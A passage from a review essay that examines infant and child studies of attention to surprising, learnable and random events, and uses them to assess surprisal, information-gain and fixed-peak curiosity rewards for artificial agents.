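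The second experiment gave a clearer result. Thirty infants, averaging 7.6 months old, watched three boxes at once, each with its own object, and one object popped up at a time. All the infants saw the same 32 sequences in different orders. Some sequences showed the same object almost every time, and others mixed all three. The coefficient was 0.269 (p = 0.013) with the model that only counts events and 0.356 (p = 0.00002) with a transitional model, which predicts each event from the one before it. In a regression with both measures of complexity, only the transitional one remained significant, which suggests that infants noticed which object tended to follow which. But the two measures are so closely related that the data can't rule out simple counting as well.

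The right-hand side of the U matters most for a curiosity reward, because any prediction-error reward already falls as events become predictable, and only a loss of interest in very surprising events would help against noise. The evidence is weaker for this side. In the second experiment, the regression for the counting model found a linear coefficient of −0.216 as well as a positive squared term, so around the average event infants became less likely to look away as surprisal rose. The positive squared term shows that the curve bends, but a curve that falls and then levels off could also produce one. The smoothed curves in both experiments do turn upwards at high surprisal, though fewer events lie at the extremes than in the middle. At least one later study, which used habituation instead of sequences like these, found no U-shaped curve.

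### Sounds and older children

In *The Goldilocks Effect in Infant Auditory Attention* (2014), the same team, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin, varied only what infants heard. They showed 34 infants aged seven and eight months a box that opened every two seconds to reveal the same toy. Each opening came with one of up to three sounds, such as a flute note, a closing door or a train whistle. Because the picture never changed within a sequence, differences in when infants looked away had to come from the sounds.

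With the counting model, the raw data formed a U with its low point near 2 bits, but the effect disappeared once the regression controlled for the usual timing of look-aways. The transitional model still produced a significant U. Infants were also about 1.7 times as likely to look away when a sound occurred for the first time in a sequence, even after controlling for its surprisal, and this is when a novelty bonus would be highest.

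The auditory results come from a minority of trials. The researchers discarded 40.9 per cent of trials because the infant watched fewer than four events, too few to form expectations, and further exclusions left an average of 11.5 of the 32 sequences per infant. Kidd and colleagues add that the U-shaped pattern may not reflect a search for learnable material, since a simple perceptual filter that discards observations too surprising to be plausible would produce the same pattern.

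The preference also seems to outlast infancy. In *Visual Attention Preference for Intermediate Predictability in Young Children* (2021), Cubit, Canale and colleagues showed 72 children aged three to six objects that popped out of four windows, without telling them where to look. Both models gave a significant but shallow U-shaped curve. The curves looked similar regardless of the children's age or their scores on three tests of attention, flexibility and processing speed. That comparison could easily have missed a modest difference, because it split the sample in half and checked whether two wide uncertainty bands overlapped. The children also came mostly from white, middle- or higher-income families in one American city.

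To make the coefficients easier to compare, the table gives each one as the percentage increase in the chance of looking away per unit of squared complexity.

| Experiment | Participants | Counting model | Transitional model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 42 infants | 5% | not reported |
| Three boxes | 30 infants | 31% | 43% |
| Sounds | 34 infants | 1% (not significant) | 15% |
| Four windows | 72 children | 6% | 6% |

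The U-shaped curve appears repeatedly, but its depth varies several-fold, and the model that shows it best changes from one experiment to the next. Testing two models also gives researchers two chances to find a significant curve. None of these experiments measured learning, and Cubit and colleagues say they do not know whether attending to moderately predictable events helped the children learn more.

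### Individual infants

The average could be U-shaped even if no infant preferred events of intermediate complexity. If half the infants looked away only when events were too predictable, and the other half only when events were too surprising, the group average would show infants looking away at both extremes.

In *Rich analysis and rational models* (2014), Piantadosi, Kidd and Aslin examined this possibility with data from 41 infants who had watched the three-box displays. They estimated a separate curve for each infant, which could be flat, rise, fall or form a U. Most infants had a U, and only two had one arm that rose more than twice as high as the other. The team then simulated 41 infants, half of whom preferred predictable events and half surprising ones. The method classified all but one correctly, so it would probably have detected a mixture of the two types in the real data.

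The curves for individual infants are still rough. Each infant's estimate drew partly on the group average, and exploratory analyses that didn't use the group average gave no robust results, even with 32 trials per infant. The study is therefore stronger evidence against a split into two opposite groups than for the exact curve of any one infant.

It also changed the preferred number of bits. Piantadosi and colleagues modeled forgetting by weighting an event i steps back by (i + 1)^−λ instead of 1. The best-fitting λ for the infants was about 4, so the latest event counts as 1/16 of an observation and the one before it as 1/81. They also estimated α at about 0.1. After seeing object A and then object B, a learner with these settings gives A, B and the unseen C probabilities of 0.30, 0.43 and 0.27, whereas the 2012 model, with perfect memory, would give 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20. These settings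 moved the low point of the group's curve to about 1 bit.

The three infant analyses put the preferred surprisal near 1, 1.25 and 2 bits. The preferred level depends on the display and on the memory assumptions in the model, so an engineer can't use these data to choose a universal setting for a curiosity reward.

### Monkeys that look and monkeys that choose

In *Macaques preferentially attend to intermediately surprising information* (2022), Wu, Blanchard and colleagues showed 80 three-box sequences to five male rhesus monkeys. The monkeys received a small drop of water every 1.5 seconds wherever they looked, which kept them at the task without rewarding them for watching any particular event. The monkeys moved their eyes fastest to objects of intermediate surprisal, and all five showed a similar pattern.

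The monkeys' look-aways also formed a U, but other factors explained most of it. The coefficient on the squared term fell from 29.0 to 6.4, and its p-value rose to 0.04, after controlling for factors such as repeated objects and the distance between successive objects. These coefficients aren't comparable with the infants' because they come from a different kind of regression. With the transitional model, the U disappeared under the same controls. This is the opposite of the auditory result in infants, where only the transitional model held up. Wu and colleagues suggest that the monkeys' earlier laboratory training, in which overall frequencies mattered more than order, may explain the difference.

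A curiosity reward has to govern an agent's actions, and what an animal looks at only partly predicts what it would work to bring about. In *Intrinsic recreation of moderately uncertain events in macaques*, Iki, Iwaoki and colleagues (2026) therefore let Japanese macaques choose between two buttons on a touchscreen. Each button made a cartoon puppet pop up twice from behind a hedge, and the monkeys received no food for pressing either. One button added intermediate noise to the puppet's position. The other added low noise in the first experiment. In the second, it added high noise, so the puppet could appear anywhere along the hedge.

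Monkeys favour certain colours and sides of a screen, so the team compared these choices with a baseline in which the buttons produced only the usual tones and no puppet. The predicted share of choices for intermediate noise rose from 47.5 to 57.1 per cent in the first experiment and from 46.4 to 59.9 per cent in the second. The monkeys also took about half as long to return to the intermediate-noise button as to the low-noise one, and about a third as long as to the high-noise one.

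The effects are modest and the sample is small. Of 11 monkeys, eight used the first game enough for the team to analyse their choices, and five used the second enough. Without the baseline comparison, neither experiment shows a clear preference, because the uncertainty ranges for both estimates include 50 per cent.

The buttons differed in noise and also in how much there was to learn about the puppet's position. The low-noise puppet stayed in one area, and the high-noise puppet had no usual place. The intermediate puppet's usual place moved every five presses of its button, so the monkeys repeatedly had a new place to learn. Monkeys would choose this button whether they wanted to learn or simply liked moderate unpredictability. Iki and colleagues interpret the preference as a way to gain information, but their design does not separate the two motives.

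### A reward with a fixed peak

An engineer could use the infants' attention curve directly as a reward function. *Automated Curriculum Learning by Rewarding Temporally Rare Events* (2018) mentions an earlier agent in a simple three-dimensional environment that received its highest reward for moderate novelty. Some training methods for language models also reward tasks of intermediate difficulty. The analysis below is original and derives from the definition of surprisal, not from the infant studies.

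Let s be the surprisal of an event under the agent's current forecast, and let the intrinsic reward be

r_intrinsic = exp(−(s − 1.25)² / (2w²))

This is a bell curve with a maximum of 1 at 1.25 bits. The width w sets how quickly the reward falls on either side. The figures below use w = 0.25 bits and assume the agent already knows how often each outcome occurs.

| What the agent watches | Surprisal | Average reward per observation |
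|---|---|---|
| A lamp that is always on | about 0 bits | about 0 |
| A fair coin | 1 bit | 0.61 |
| A random source with outcomes of probability 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16 | 1.25 bits on 84% of draws, 2.64 on the rest | 0.84 |
| A television with 1,000 equally likely pictures | 10 bits | about 0 |

The reward fades on the lamp, so it passes the mastery test, and it gives the agent no reason to watch a television with a thousand random pictures. But it fails the noise test on the source in the third row. The reward peaks at a surprisal of 1.25 bits, which corresponds to a probability of 2^−1.25, or 0.42. A random source can have two outcomes with this probability and a third with the remaining 0.16. The agent then earns the maximum reward on 84 per cent of draws forever, although it has nothing left to learn.

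Suppose this source replaces the coin at the entrance to the earlier maze. Drawing from it forever is worth 0.1 × 0.84 / (1 − 0.99) = 8.4, compared with 1 for the exit and 10 for the coin under plain surprisal, so the peak barely reduces the incentive to stay. A learner that starts from a uniform prior collects a total of about 0.64 over its first hundred looks at the steady lamp. It therefore gets less reward from learning the lamp completely than from one average draw from the random source.

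Moving the peak does not remove the problem. If the peak is at s* bits, an event on the peak has probability p = 2^−s*, and a random source can have as many of these outcomes as fit into a total probability of 1. With that many, they make up more than half of all draws for any peak above zero. The problem is worse at two of the other values from the infant analyses, 1 bit and 2 bits. Every toss of a fair coin lands on a 1-bit peak, and every draw from four equally likely outcomes lands on a 2-bit peak. A wider bell would let more sources earn a high reward.

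The alarm machine that Viteri and colleagues analysed contains a trap of this kind. The button the agent presses determines the digit on the live display, and a fair coin determines the colour, so each response has a surprisal of 1 bit. Under the fixed-peak reward, the agent earns 0.61 for each response but almost nothing after an inspection, because the display stays off. This reward therefore leads the agent to skip the inspection, as plain surprisal does.

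A fixed peak can also reward ignorance, which fails the knowledge test. On the lamp that alternates between on and off, a learner that only counts how often each state occurs keeps receiving a reward of about 0.61 per look, while one that remembers the previous state soon receives almost none. If the agent's behaviour affects how well its model learns, the reward favours behaviour that keeps the model moderately wrong. The agent also has little reason to stay long enough to learn a pattern whose surprisal starts well above the peak. For example, the first event in a game with eight equally likely outcomes has a surprisal of 3 bits and brings almost no reward, even if the sequence follows a simple rule.

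Infants did not get stuck in this way. In the 2012 one-box experiment, the object appeared at random, and many boxes produced events close to the preferred surprisal for as long as the infant watched. Yet infants watched for the full minute in only 2.4 per cent of trials. The regression includes this general tendency to look away in its baseline and estimates the U-shaped effect of surprisal relative to that baseline, so an engineer who copies only the U leaves out part of what ended the infants' looking.

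If the reward also declined with time, the agent would spend less time on each random source, but it could move on to a new one. It would also leave a hard but learnable pattern just as soon. The surprisal of a single event cannot distinguish the two cases, because an event can carry 1.25 bits whether it comes from a loaded die or from a rule the agent has half learned. Only a series of events can separate them, by showing whether the agent's predictions improve.

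## Infant attention to patterns that can be learned

If infants want to learn, and not just to experience moderately surprising events, they should pay attention for longer to patterns they can learn than to ones they can't. The closest infant version of a noisy TV appears in *Infants avoid 'labouring in vain'* (Gerken, Balcomb and Minton, 2011). The researchers played lists of Russian words to 17-month-olds from mainly English-speaking homes and measured how long the infants listened.

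### Russian words with and without a pattern

Gerken and colleagues call a set of examples learnable if a learner can generalise from it rather than only memorise it. The numbers 42, 56, 14 and 21 are all multiples of 7, so a learner can store them compactly and guess that 70 belongs with them. The numbers 42, 56, 15 and 23 follow no obvious rule.

The unlearnable list in the first experiment had a rule that infants could not find. In both lists, feminine words ended in *oj* or *u* and masculine words in *ya* or *yem*, so a learner who knows the two classes can hear a new stem with *oj* and predict that it also takes *u*. In the learnable list, half the feminine stems also ended in *k* and half the masculine stems in *tel*, which gave infants a second clue to a word's class. The unlearnable list lacked these markers, and decades of research had found that infants and adults do not work out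 the classes without them. In one earlier study, 17-month-olds heard one of the two kinds of list for a fixed two minutes, and only those who heard the markers learned the classes.

In the 2011 experiments, each infant heard a single list while a checkerboard was on the screen. A trial lasted until the infant looked away for two seconds. Infants counted as habituated once they looked for less than half as long over four trials as they had over the first four. Each group had 15 infants.

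| | Learnable list | Unlearnable list |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, average time to habituate | 149.7 seconds | 83.7 seconds |
| Experiment 1, average number of trials | 22.9 | 14.9 |
| Experiment 2, average time to habituate | 115.4 seconds | 64.3 seconds |
| Experiment 2, average number of trials | 20.5 | 13.6 |

All four differences are statistically significant, but their size is uncertain because the groups were so small. The reported averages and spreads imply 95 per cent confidence intervals of about 23 to 109 seconds for the first difference in time and 19 to 83 seconds for the second. In both experiments, infants attended to the unlearnable list for about 56 per cent as long as to the learnable one. They could hardly have ignored it, because a learner has to listen to a list for a while to find out that there is nothing more to learn from it.

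The first result could also mean that infants simply like hearing *k* and *tel* repeated, so the second experiment put these markers in both lists. For the learnable list, which they called anti-Russian, Gerken and colleagues swapped the endings so that feminine stems took masculine endings and vice versa. The unlearnable list combined Russian with anti-Russian, so every stem could take all four endings and the markers no longer predicted anything. Any sound that infants enjoyed in anti-Russian was also in the combined list, yet they stopped listening to the combined list sooner. The speaker probably pronounced the incorrect forms less fluently, but that cannot explain why infants listened longer to anti-Russian, because half of the combined list was genuine Russian.

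Combining the two languages also doubled the number of words. Gerken and colleagues accepted this confound because leaving words out might have removed the sounds that attracted infants. They doubt that it caused the result, since the first experiment used lists of equal length and produced a similar difference.

The extra words rule out some explanations. A novelty bonus or a prediction-error reward would be higher for the longer, combined list, so infants did not behave as if they were motivated by either. Once a learner knows the class of a stem in anti-Russian, two endings remain possible, each with a surprisal of about 1 bit. In the combined list, four endings remain possible, at about 2 bits each. But infants who avoid very surprising events, as the U-shaped curve from Kidd and colleagues suggests they do, would also stop attending to the combined list early. The experiment is therefore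 good evidence that infants do not seek unpredictability for its own sake, but weaker evidence that they monitor their own learning.

In the second experiment, 23 of the 53 infants cried or became fussy before they habituated, compared with five of 36 in the first. The dropouts were split fairly evenly between the two lists, with 10 on the learnable one and 13 on the other. But an infant who was still listening when the crying began counts as missing rather than as a long listener, so the averages describe only infants who stayed calm long enough to habituate.

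Gerken and colleagues did not test what the infants had learned, and they had not confirmed that infants can learn anti-Russian. They point out that infants in the earlier study needed about 150 seconds to learn the Russian classes, almost exactly the average listening time for the learnable list in their first experiment. This may be a coincidence. Infants stopped listening to anti-Russian after 115 seconds, although its rule has the same structure.

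They also counted how often listening time rose from one trial to the next during the first eight trials. It rose 3.47 times on average for learnable lists and 3.0 times for unlearnable ones, and they suggest that infants hearing the learnable lists kept making small discoveries. However, listening times that fluctuate randomly around a steady level would rise in half of the seven changes between trials, or 3.5 times on average. If infants simply lost interest more slowly in the learnable lists, without making discoveries, that would explain the difference equally well.

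Habituation time may also reflect how fast infants process information rather than how curious they are. Poli, Ghilardi and colleagues gave 106 eight-month-olds a standard habituation task and a visual learning task (*Individual differences in processing speed and curiosity explain infant habituation*). According to de Boer and colleagues, performance on the habituation task was related to infants' processing speed but not to how closely their looking followed information gain. Infants may have spent longer on the learnable words because those words took more processing, whether or not they found the learning rewarding.

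### Surprise, predictability and information gain

Gerken and colleagues could classify a whole list as learnable or unlearnable, but they had no measure of how much could be learned from each word. In 2020, Poli, Serino and colleagues used simpler material, so they could use an ideal-learner model to estimate how much could be learned from each event.

The study included 50 eight-month-olds and used 16 sequences of trials. In each trial, a shape appeared in the centre of the screen for one second, vanished for three quarters of a second and then reappeared in one of four quadrants for a second and a half. A sequence had up to 15 trials with the same shape and stopped if the infant looked away for one second. The shape reappeared in the same quadrant on every trial in four sequences, on 80 per cent of trials in six and on 60 per cent in the other six.

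The ideal learner gives each trial a value for surprise (its surprisal), information gain, and predictability, which describes how regular the sequence has been so far. Late in a sequence, surprise and information gain diverge, as they did when the steady lamp went out. The table applies the ideal learner's formula to a few possible events.

| Event | Surprise | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Trial 1, any quadrant | 2 bits | 0.078 bits |
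| Trial 8, same quadrant as the first seven | 0.46 bits | 0.0019 bits |
| Trial 8, new quadrant after seven in another | 3.46 bits | 0.041 bits |
| Trial 15, new quadrant after fourteen in another | 4.17 bits | 0.027 bits |

The unexpected event on trial 15 is about twice as surprising as the first trial, but its information gain is only about a third as large. The Donders Institute's *How Infants are master learners*, a plain-language account of the study, describes a similar case in which a shape that almost always goes to the top left suddenly goes elsewhere. The institute concludes that the infant is surprised but learns nothing new. That is slightly too strong, because within a sequence the ideal learner still learns more from the unexpected event than from another expected one. Researchers have to compare events at different points in a sequence to separate surprise from information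 gain.

Information gain best predicted when infants looked away from a sequence, which they tended to do once they had little left to learn from it. Surprise and predictability also influenced their looking, but less strongly.

Rietvelt's bachelor's thesis, *Individual differences in infants’ cognitive abilities underlying learning* (2020), reanalysed the look-aways after adding data from more infants, for a total of 70. It used Bayes factors, which measure how strongly data favour one hypothesis over another. The Bayes factor for an effect of information gain was 17.44, which is strong evidence. For surprise it was 0.17, or about six to one against an effect. But the model allowed only a straight-line effect of surprise, so it could have missed a U-shaped one. The 95 per cent interval for the weight of information gain was also very wide and just included zero.

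### Discounting later evidence

In this task, nearly all the useful information comes in the first few trials of a sequence. An infant who noticed this could pay less attention to the later trials of each new sequence. Poli and colleagues (2023) tested for such meta-learning, or learning how to learn. They added 40 infants to the original 50 and analysed the 73 who had watched at least 20 trials.

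They assumed that an infant's looking follows a weighted version of the ideal learner's information gain:

weighted gain = (a + b × s) × exp(−t × (c + d × s)) × information gain

Here t is the number of the trial within its sequence and s is the number of the sequence. If b is positive, infants give more weight to information in general as they see more sequences, which matters most for the early trials because they carry the most information. If d is positive, infants increasingly discount the later trials. The estimate of d was 0.065 (94 per cent interval 0.031 to 0.102), while the estimate of b was 0.003 and did not differ reliably from zero. Infants learned to discount late evidence but showed no sign of learning to value early evidence more. The model allowed separately for a general decline in attention, so fatigue is an unlikely cause.

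The infants also seem to have learned faster as the session went on. In later sequences, their eyes reached the favoured quadrant sooner, even in the early trials.

The order of events limits how far this result extends. Every infant saw the sequences in the same order, starting with a fully predictable one, and the informative trials always came first. Infants watched about seven of the 16 sequences on average, so only the more persistent ones supplied data on the later sequences. Poli and colleagues suggest testing sequences in which the information arrives midway. The same test would be useful for an artificial agent with a discount like this, because the agent would spend less time on a noisy TV but would also tend to leave a source whose pattern begins late.

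The study reports a puzzling negative coefficient (−0.57) linking information gain to looking time, which on its face means that infants looked for less time at more informative events. The study does not explain the negative sign, and a later analysis of many of the same infants found the opposite.

### Information gain at eight months and IQ at three

That later analysis is the 2025 study by de Boer and colleagues, who invited the same 90 infants back at age three and a half for an intelligence test. They had usable eye-tracking data and complete test scores for 60 children.

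The team first repeated the group analysis with looking time at each target. Infants looked longer when a trial offered more information gain (p = 0.002), while surprise made no detectable difference (p = 0.37). Infants also looked longer in less predictable sequences (p = 0.004), which the 2020 study had not found for looking time. They moved their eyes about 180 milliseconds faster to the favoured quadrant than to the others, so they had learned something about where the shapes would appear. The agreement with the 2020 result on information gain is weaker evidence than an independent replication would be, because the two studies share infants. The 2023 study and Rietvelt's thesis also share infants, so these are all analyses of one growing data set.

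De Boer and colleagues then estimated how closely each infant's looking time followed information gain and compared this sensitivity with later IQ. If infants who follow information gain more closely go on to learn more, the strategy may be useful as well as common. In their preregistered analysis, the researchers found no evidence of a linear relationship (p = 0.27).

However, the team had decided before analysing the data to use an additive model instead, which lets the data determine the shape of a smooth curve. In this model, sensitivity to information gain explained 22 per cent of the variation in IQ (p = 0.006). The curve was nearly flat for most children and rose only among the most sensitive third. De Boer and colleagues suggest that strong curiosity in infancy boosts later learning, but that weak curiosity doesn't harm it.

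The result depends heavily on the choice of model. A flexible curve can fit chance patterns in a small sample, and a more constrained exponential curve explained only 10 per cent. When each third of the sample was analysed separately, only the top third, with 20 children, showed a relationship. The team also departed from its plan by replacing look-aways with looking time, because earlier work had found looking time better for measuring individual differences, and by adding a rule that excluded one outlying infant. It explains all three changes openly and made them before looking at the main result. The link still needs testing in a new sample, preferably a more varied one, because the children's average IQ was 106 and 93 per cent had at least one parent with higher education.

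### A test with pure noise

Every sequence in the Poli task had a favoured quadrant, so infants always had something to learn. The results therefore don't settle how infants would respond to pure noise, where the shape appears in a random quadrant every time. The 60 per cent sequences still contained a lot of irreducible uncertainty. Even an observer who knows the exact probabilities faces an average surprisal of 1.6 bits per trial, compared with 2 bits for pure noise. If infants look longer as predictability falls, as de Boer and colleagues found, pure noise might hold their attention longer.

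The ideal learner's figures are also a reason to run the test. The next table uses the formula from the 2023 study to compare a sequence that always uses the same quadrant with a completely random one. The random column shows the average over all possible random sequences.

| Trial | Information gain, same quadrant | Information gain, random quadrant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.078 bits | 0.078 bits |
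| 2 | 0.029 bits | 0.060 bits |
| 8 | 0.0019 bits | 0.018 bits |
| 15 | 0.0004 bits | 0.0070 bits |
| Total over 15 trials | 0.15 bits | 0.39 bits |

The random sequence yields more than twice as much total information gain as the constant sequence, although the learner ends up no better at predicting it. Average surprisal for the random sequence starts at 2 bits and is about 2.1 on trial 15, because the learner keeps adjusting its forecast to chance runs. For the constant sequence, surprisal falls from 2 bits to 0.26. A constant sequence yields the least information gain of any sequence, since every event confirms what the learner already expects most.

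Over 15 trials, infants who follow information gain should stay longer with the random sequence, while infants who follow learning progress, in the sense of a fall in their own prediction error, should prefer the constant one, at least until they have mastered it. The word-list experiments fit the second prediction better, but they used older infants and very different material. The choice between these measures matters to engineers because a reward based on information gain can draw an agent towards noise for a while before the reward fades.

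A good experiment would compare a fixed cycle through the four quadrants with the same quadrants in random order. Each quadrant would appear equally often in both, so a difference in looking could not come from the number of items, as it could with the combined word list. A constant sequence would be a poor comparison because infants might look away from it simply because it is dull.

Random blocks are practical to use with infants. Koch and colleagues (2020) report a task in which 35 infants saw images at three screen locations. The images followed a repeating five-step order for three blocks, appeared in random order in the fourth, and returned to the repeating order in the last. The whole task took under three minutes. The researchers measured how quickly infants moved their eyes to each image, which can show whether they have learned the order. A noise experiment would also need this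 measure, preferably with a separate group of infants tested first to confirm that babies of that age can learn the repeating order.

The experiment would also have to let infants look away and come back. In the Poli task, looking away ends the sequence, whereas a curious agent can return to its television again and again. In *Exploration in 4-year-old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues gave 102 children a touchscreen game that allowed more freedom. The children guessed where characters were hiding, based on predictable but noisy patterns, and could switch to a different character whenever they liked. An infant version could keep two shapes available, one moving in a cycle and the other at random, and let infants choose between them by looking.

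The sequences would have to run longer than in the Poli task, where infants watched about eight trials of each sequence on average. Eight random trials can easily seem to favour one quadrant, so an infant who stayed that long might still reasonably be looking for a pattern. Repeated visits to the same random source would show whether infants lose interest in it.

Fifteen infants per group would probably be too few. Gerken and colleagues found differences in listening time larger than one standard deviation, but if the true effect of noise were half a standard deviation, researchers would need about 64 infants in each of two separate groups for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. They should also decide in advance how to treat infants who cry while still watching. Survival analysis can include these infants by recording that they had not looked away when the session ended, but this works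 only if the crying is unrelated to how interesting they found the sequence.

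## Competing explanations of infant looking

Infants may turn away from a repeated picture for several reasons, but only one, that they have finished learning from it, suggests an objective that an engineer could write into a reward. Looking times alone are rarely enough to identify the reason, though some accounts of infant looking make different predictions.

### From familiar to new

The psychologists Michael Hunter and Elinor Ames proposed in 1988 that attention depends on how much of a stimulus an infant has stored in memory. After a brief look at a toy, the infant has only a partial memory of it, so the infant prefers that toy to a new one. Once the memory is complete, the infant prefers the new toy.

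Hunter and Ames did not say how to measure the amount of encoding, so critics object that their account can explain any result after the fact. Suppose researchers show infants a picture for 30 seconds and then measure how long they look at it and at a new one. If the infants look longer at the new picture, a defender of the account can say they had finished encoding the old one. If they look longer at the old picture, the defender can say they had not finished. If they look equally at both, the defender can say they were halfway between the two preferences. Researchers can test the account only if they vary the exposure and state in advance which way the preference should move. *ManyBabies 5*, a study planned across many laboratories, is designed to test it this way, taking into account the infants' age and the familiarity and complexity of what they see.

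### The RANCH model

RANCH (Rational Action, Noisy Choice for Habituation) replaces the verbal account with a calculation. It treats looking as a series of small decisions about whether to continue.

First, an image-recognition network turns each picture into a list of numbers, which the model's developers compress to three. Pictures in which the network detects similar features get similar numbers. At each moment of looking, the simulated infant receives only a noisy sample of these numbers, so it needs many samples to learn what the picture looks like.

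The simulated infant assumes that the pictures it sees belong to a single category, with an average appearance and some spread around it. After each sample, it updates its beliefs about both by Bayes' rule. It then calculates the expected information gain from one more sample and compares it with a constant, which stands for what it could learn by looking somewhere else:

P(keep looking) = exp(EIG_next) / (exp(EIG_next) + exp(EIG_elsewhere))

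If the expected information gain (EIG) from the next sample equals that from looking elsewhere, the chance of another look is 50 per cent. If it is one unit lower, the chance falls to 27 per cent. The developers assume that looking time rises linearly with the number of samples.

These rules produce habituation without an extra term for boredom. Each sample leaves less to learn from the next, so the simulated infant becomes more likely to look away. A new picture differs from the average the simulated infant has learned, so there is more to learn again, and looking recovers.

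The noise in this model comes from the infant's own eyes and brain, unlike the noise on a television, and the infant can average it out by looking for longer. This gives infants a reason to keep looking at a picture that never changes, which models based on sequences of events do not give them. The model's constant for looking elsewhere is also useful to engineers, because a learner that compares sources will leave one once another offers more. A reward with a fixed peak at 1.25 bits gives an agent no reason to leave a random source that stays at that level.

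### Testing RANCH with 103 infants

The developers tested 103 infants aged seven to ten months over video calls. In each exposure, a curtain opened on screen, a cartoon animal moved for three seconds and the curtain closed. After zero to nine exposures, the infant saw either the same animal or a new one, and they measured how long the infant looked before turning away for two seconds. Each infant completed up to six rounds, covering three different numbers of exposures.

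Hunter and Ames's account predicts that infants will prefer the familiar animal after a few exposures. A preference for intermediate surprisal, like the one Kidd and colleagues reported, predicts that looking will follow a curve that bends as exposures increase, because repetition makes the familiar animal less surprising and a new one more so. Infants in the study showed neither pattern. They looked steadily less at the familiar animal as exposures increased, and they never preferred it. After eight exposures they looked about 2.3 times as long at a new animal as at the familiar one, and after nine about 1.7 times as long.

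The developers then replaced expected information gain in the model with either the information gain from the latest sample or that sample's surprisal. The two versions based on information gain fitted about equally well. The surprisal version fitted worse for both infants and 470 adults who moved through similar animations by pressing a key, mainly because it predicted the wrong pattern of looking at familiar animals. The model also fitted badly when the developers removed perceptual noise or replaced learning with random decisions about when to look away.

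The tie between expected and realised information gain is unsurprising, because a repeated picture rarely provides a sample far from what the learner expects. The two differ when something rare happens, as when the steady lamp went out. An experiment would need such events to show whether infants look in order to learn or keep looking because they have just learned something. An engineer also has to choose between rewarding expected gain, which sends an agent towards places it predicts will be informative, and rewarding realised gain, which reinforces looking only after the agent has learned something.

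A second experiment tested whether the model could predict new results using the settings from the first. After eight or nine exposures to one animal, 123 infants saw the same animal again or a changed display. They looked about 40 per cent longer when a second copy of the animal appeared or when a fruit or vegetable replaced it, and about 20 per cent longer at a different animal, although this last difference could be due to chance. Turning the animal to face the other way made little difference. The model explained 66 per cent of the variation in infants' looking, but it predicted that they would look longer at a different animal than at a second copy, and they did the opposite. The developers suggest that infants notice how many objects there are, which the model cannot represent because it was built for single objects.

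These results favour information gain over surprisal for repeated pictures, but they do not refute the studies of random sequences. The same animal appeared in every exposure, so the display contained no irreducible uncertainty, and infants never had to choose between a learnable source and a noisy one. Kidd and colleagues, by contrast, showed boxes that could remain unpredictable for as long as the infant watched. The developers also could not compare RANCH directly with the older models, because those models do not specify when an infant will look away.

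The choice of pictures may also have affected the results. With an earlier set, infants did not reliably habituate or prefer either familiar or new pictures, so the team switched to more appealing animals and added the curtains. The results therefore come from displays redesigned to hold infants' attention. The study could also have missed a weak preference for familiar pictures, as the developers acknowledge.

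### Why the best preference depends on the environment

A single kind of curiosity could explain why infants prefer novelty in one experiment and intermediate complexity in another. In *Reconciling Novelty and Complexity through a Rational Analysis of Curiosity* (2020), Dubey and Griffiths argue that curiosity directs people to whatever will most improve their ability to respond well in the future. On their account, the value of studying something depends on how likely learners are to need that knowledge and how much one more exposure would improve their response.

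A simple example shows how both preferences can follow from this principle. Suppose that after h exposures to an item, a learner responds to it correctly with probability 1 − e^(−h). One more exposure then raises that probability by about 0.63 × e^(−h). The value of that exposure is this improvement multiplied by the chance of meeting the item again. The table shows this value for two environments, in arbitrary units.

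| Exposures so far | Value if every item is equally likely to return | Value if items return in proportion to past exposures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

If past exposure doesn't predict which items will return, the learner should always study the newest item. When common items stay common, the learner should choose something between new and very familiar, because a completely new item is probably a rare one that it won't need again, and there is little left to learn from a very familiar one. If learning took five times as many exposures, the best item to study would be one seen about five times instead of once. The best level of complexity therefore depends on the learner, which is another reason not to copy infants' preferred number of bits into an artificial agent.

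Dubey and Griffiths also tested the idea in experiments on people's curiosity. *A rational analysis of curiosity* (Dubey and Griffiths, 2017) reported that the relationship between people's confidence and their curiosity changed considerably with the environment. The participants were not infants, though, and it is unclear which environment an infant assumes it is in. In the RANCH experiment, the same animal kept coming back, which should have favoured a peak at intermediate familiarity, but no peak appeared. One could reply that infants relied on their experience outside the experiment, where cartoon animals come and go. But if researchers can choose the infant's assumptions after seeing the results, this account becomes as hard to refute as Hunter and Ames's.

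Dubey and Griffiths's principle accounts for whether an agent will need what it learns, which information gain does not. An agent can gain a lot of information about a subject it will never need, and under their principle that knowledge has no value. Watching static has no value either, because more static does not improve the agent's responses. But the designer has to estimate which knowledge the agent will need, and a poor estimate would lead the agent to ignore things that turn out to matter.

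### Surprise, explanation and action

Looking takes little effort, but infants who can reach and grasp also reveal their interests through what they do with objects. In 2015 Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson showed 11-month-olds a ball or toy car that seemed to break the laws of physics. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the toy rolled down a slope and appeared to pass through a solid wall, or it rolled over a gap in the track without falling. Other infants saw the toy stop at the wall or drop into the gap. Infants later chose to touch and play with a toy much more often if it had seemed to do something impossible.

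Infants also matched their play to what they had seen. They were more likely to bang a toy that had seemed to pass through a wall, and more likely to drop one that had seemed to float. General excitement would not easily explain this match. It looks more like the infants were testing the particular property that had seemed to fail.

Stronger evidence comes from *Violations of expectation trigger infants to search for explanations* (Perez and Feigenson, 2022), which tested whether surprise simply makes infants more active or leads them to look for a reason. After the impossible event, some infants saw an explanation, such as a hole in the wall through which the car could have passed. These infants no longer preferred the surprising toy. The toy had not changed, and a reward for surprisal would have been given before the explanation appeared. But the explanation left less for the infants to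 find out, which fits an account based on expected information gain.

The infants were still wrong about what they could learn. The toys were ordinary and the experimenters had staged the events, so banging a car could not reveal how it had seemed to pass through the wall. Expected information gain depends on the explanations a learner considers possible. An artificial agent with a faulty camera might likewise keep testing objects that behave normally. Its reward should fade as the tests fail to change its beliefs, but only if it stops expecting the next test to change them.

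Liquin, Callaway and Lombrozo (2021), in *Developmental Change in What Elicits Curiosity*, separated surprise from expected learning more directly by asking 55 children aged five to nine how curious they were. The children played with two virtual candy machines. On a third of the turns, a squirrel secretly interfered, always giving candy in one version of the game and always taking it away in the other. After each turn, the children rated how much they wanted to know whether the squirrel had caused the result.

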